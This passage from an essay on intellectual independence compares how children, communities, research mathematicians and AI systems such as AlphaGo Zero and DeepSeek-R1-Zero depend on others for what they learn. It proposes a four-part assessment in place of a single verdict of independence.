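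The evidence on what the children discovered is weaker. Those who had the full lesson found 0.7 further functions on average, while the other groups averaged 1.0 to 1.3, but the difference did not pass the stricter statistical threshold set to account for making two comparisons. The researchers also replaced ten children who could not or would not find a function by themselves, so the groups that had to discover one may have contained children who were keener to explore.

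Teachers can change the effect through their wording. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* reports that children copy inefficient actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* suggests that the narrowing effect may help explain why hunter-gatherers, who need to be flexible, rarely teach after infancy. This conjecture fits the BaYaka less well, because most of them told interviewers that someone had taught them their skills.

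These results are a problem for a definition based on control. Nobody stopped the children from pressing the other buttons. They explored less because they reasonably judged that the teacher knew the toy. A learner who is good at choosing whom to trust may therefore discover less on her own than one who trusts nobody.

### Communities as learners

Turing thought of the search for new techniques as the work of the human community as a whole. On this view, the first premise is about the wrong kind of learner, because every mathematician relies on other people but humanity as a whole had no one else to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a related view held by anti-reductionists, who think that much of what people know depends on their belonging to a community of knowers, not on each of them evaluating every claim alone. *Socializing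 Intellectual Autonomy* quotes a milder version from Jennifer Nedelsky, who holds that individuals can be autonomous but that what makes them so is "not isolation, but relationships".

Smaller communities also rely on outsiders. Amundsen's crew learned from the Netsilik, and island peoples learn from their neighbours. If only humanity as a whole counts as an independent learner, researchers can't use the term to distinguish between the learners they might want to compare.

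A community also needs some independence among its members. Levy mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that under certain conditions larger groups are more likely to be right. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and judge separately, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the group will be right 60% of the time, the same as one person. Rogers's snerdwumps had a similar problem when too many of them copied others.

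### Do people and language models depend on others in the same way?

A critic can drop the first premise and still see a contrast between people and language models. People choose their teachers, check what they hear by acting on it, and keep learning all their lives. Some of this contrast remains in late 2026, though less than when language models could only produce text.

Engineers still decide what a model learns from during training, and after release it can choose only what to look up. People have less choice than the critic implies, since children do not choose their parents and seldom choose their schools. Still, a four-year-old who decides that an adult is unreliable may apply that judgement to everything she learns from him, and a model in pretraining has no comparable control.

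Models can now check some things too. A released model can, for instance, run a program and see whether it fails. People, including scientists, take most things on trust, and when they do check, they can still go wrong, as Burke and Wills did with nardoo. The main difference now is what each can check. A hunter finds out directly whether the ice will hold him, while a model usually gets such direct answers only from software or equipment that somebody has connected it to.

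In March 2026 Dupoux and colleagues wrote that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially *nothing*". This is too strong if learning includes what happens within a session, since Astra succeeded at unfamiliar games. But a model with fixed weights keeps what it learns in a session only if the harness stores it, while a hunter remembers what he learned last winter. This is the clearest remaining difference between such models and humans. A company can narrow it by training the next model on records of what the last one did, but then the company chooses which lessons to keep.

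### Four questions instead of one verdict

These differences all concern what a learner can do with knowledge, whoever supplied it. A single verdict of "independent" or "not independent" doesn't show them. An assessment could instead report what others supplied, who directed the learning, what the learner could check, and what the learner added. This four-part assessment is an inference from the evidence on people and machines, although several 2026 works on AI in research suggest parts of it.

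*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes kinds of autonomous discovery partly by how much mathematics the system starts with. A system given all known mathematics has to go beyond it, while a hypothetical "MathZero" would get only the foundations and have to rediscover the rest. Researchers could also train a language model on mathematics up to a certain date and compare its discoveries with those that people made afterwards. They would then know what the model had been taught far more exactly than anyone could know what a human mathematician had been taught.

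*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses six levels to describe who directs the work, based on how much people intervene. At the second-highest level, a system devises its own questions and experiments within a broad field that people set. At the highest, it also identifies which scientific problems are important. The paper warns that the levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) separates control of the work from the authority to validate it. If people still have to decide whether an AI system's results are valid and new, the paper rates the system no higher than "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", even if it carries out long stretches of research.

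One rating for a whole project can mislead. *ZGCM-1* (2026) rates how autonomously AI tools worked on different parts of building a language model. The tools reached level 4, where the AI works independently towards goals that people set, in running experiments and deploying the model. They were at level 2 in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm, and never exceeded level 3 there. A person's independence can also vary between parts of a task. A hunter may depend on his elders for the design of his harpoon but keep his footing without anyone's help.

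| Learner | What others supplied | Who directed the learning | What it could check | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic seal hunter | tools, clothing, methods | elders, then himself | whether the hunt succeeded, but not always why | his own skill, knowledge of this year's ice, perhaps an improvement |
| Research mathematician | notation, theorems, often the problem | teachers, then herself | each step of her own proof | a new theorem |
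| AlphaGo Zero | rules, search method, network design | engineers | who won each game | superhuman play, some new variations |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | trillions of tokens of text, practice questions | engineers | whether its answers earned a reward | more reliable reasoning, and possibly new abilities |

In the last column, a report has to state for whom something was new. AlphaGo Zero, for example, discovered some corner sequences that were new to it but familiar to every Go professional. For a commercial model, usually only the developer can give a complete account of what others supplied, and the developer has an interest in keeping that entry short.
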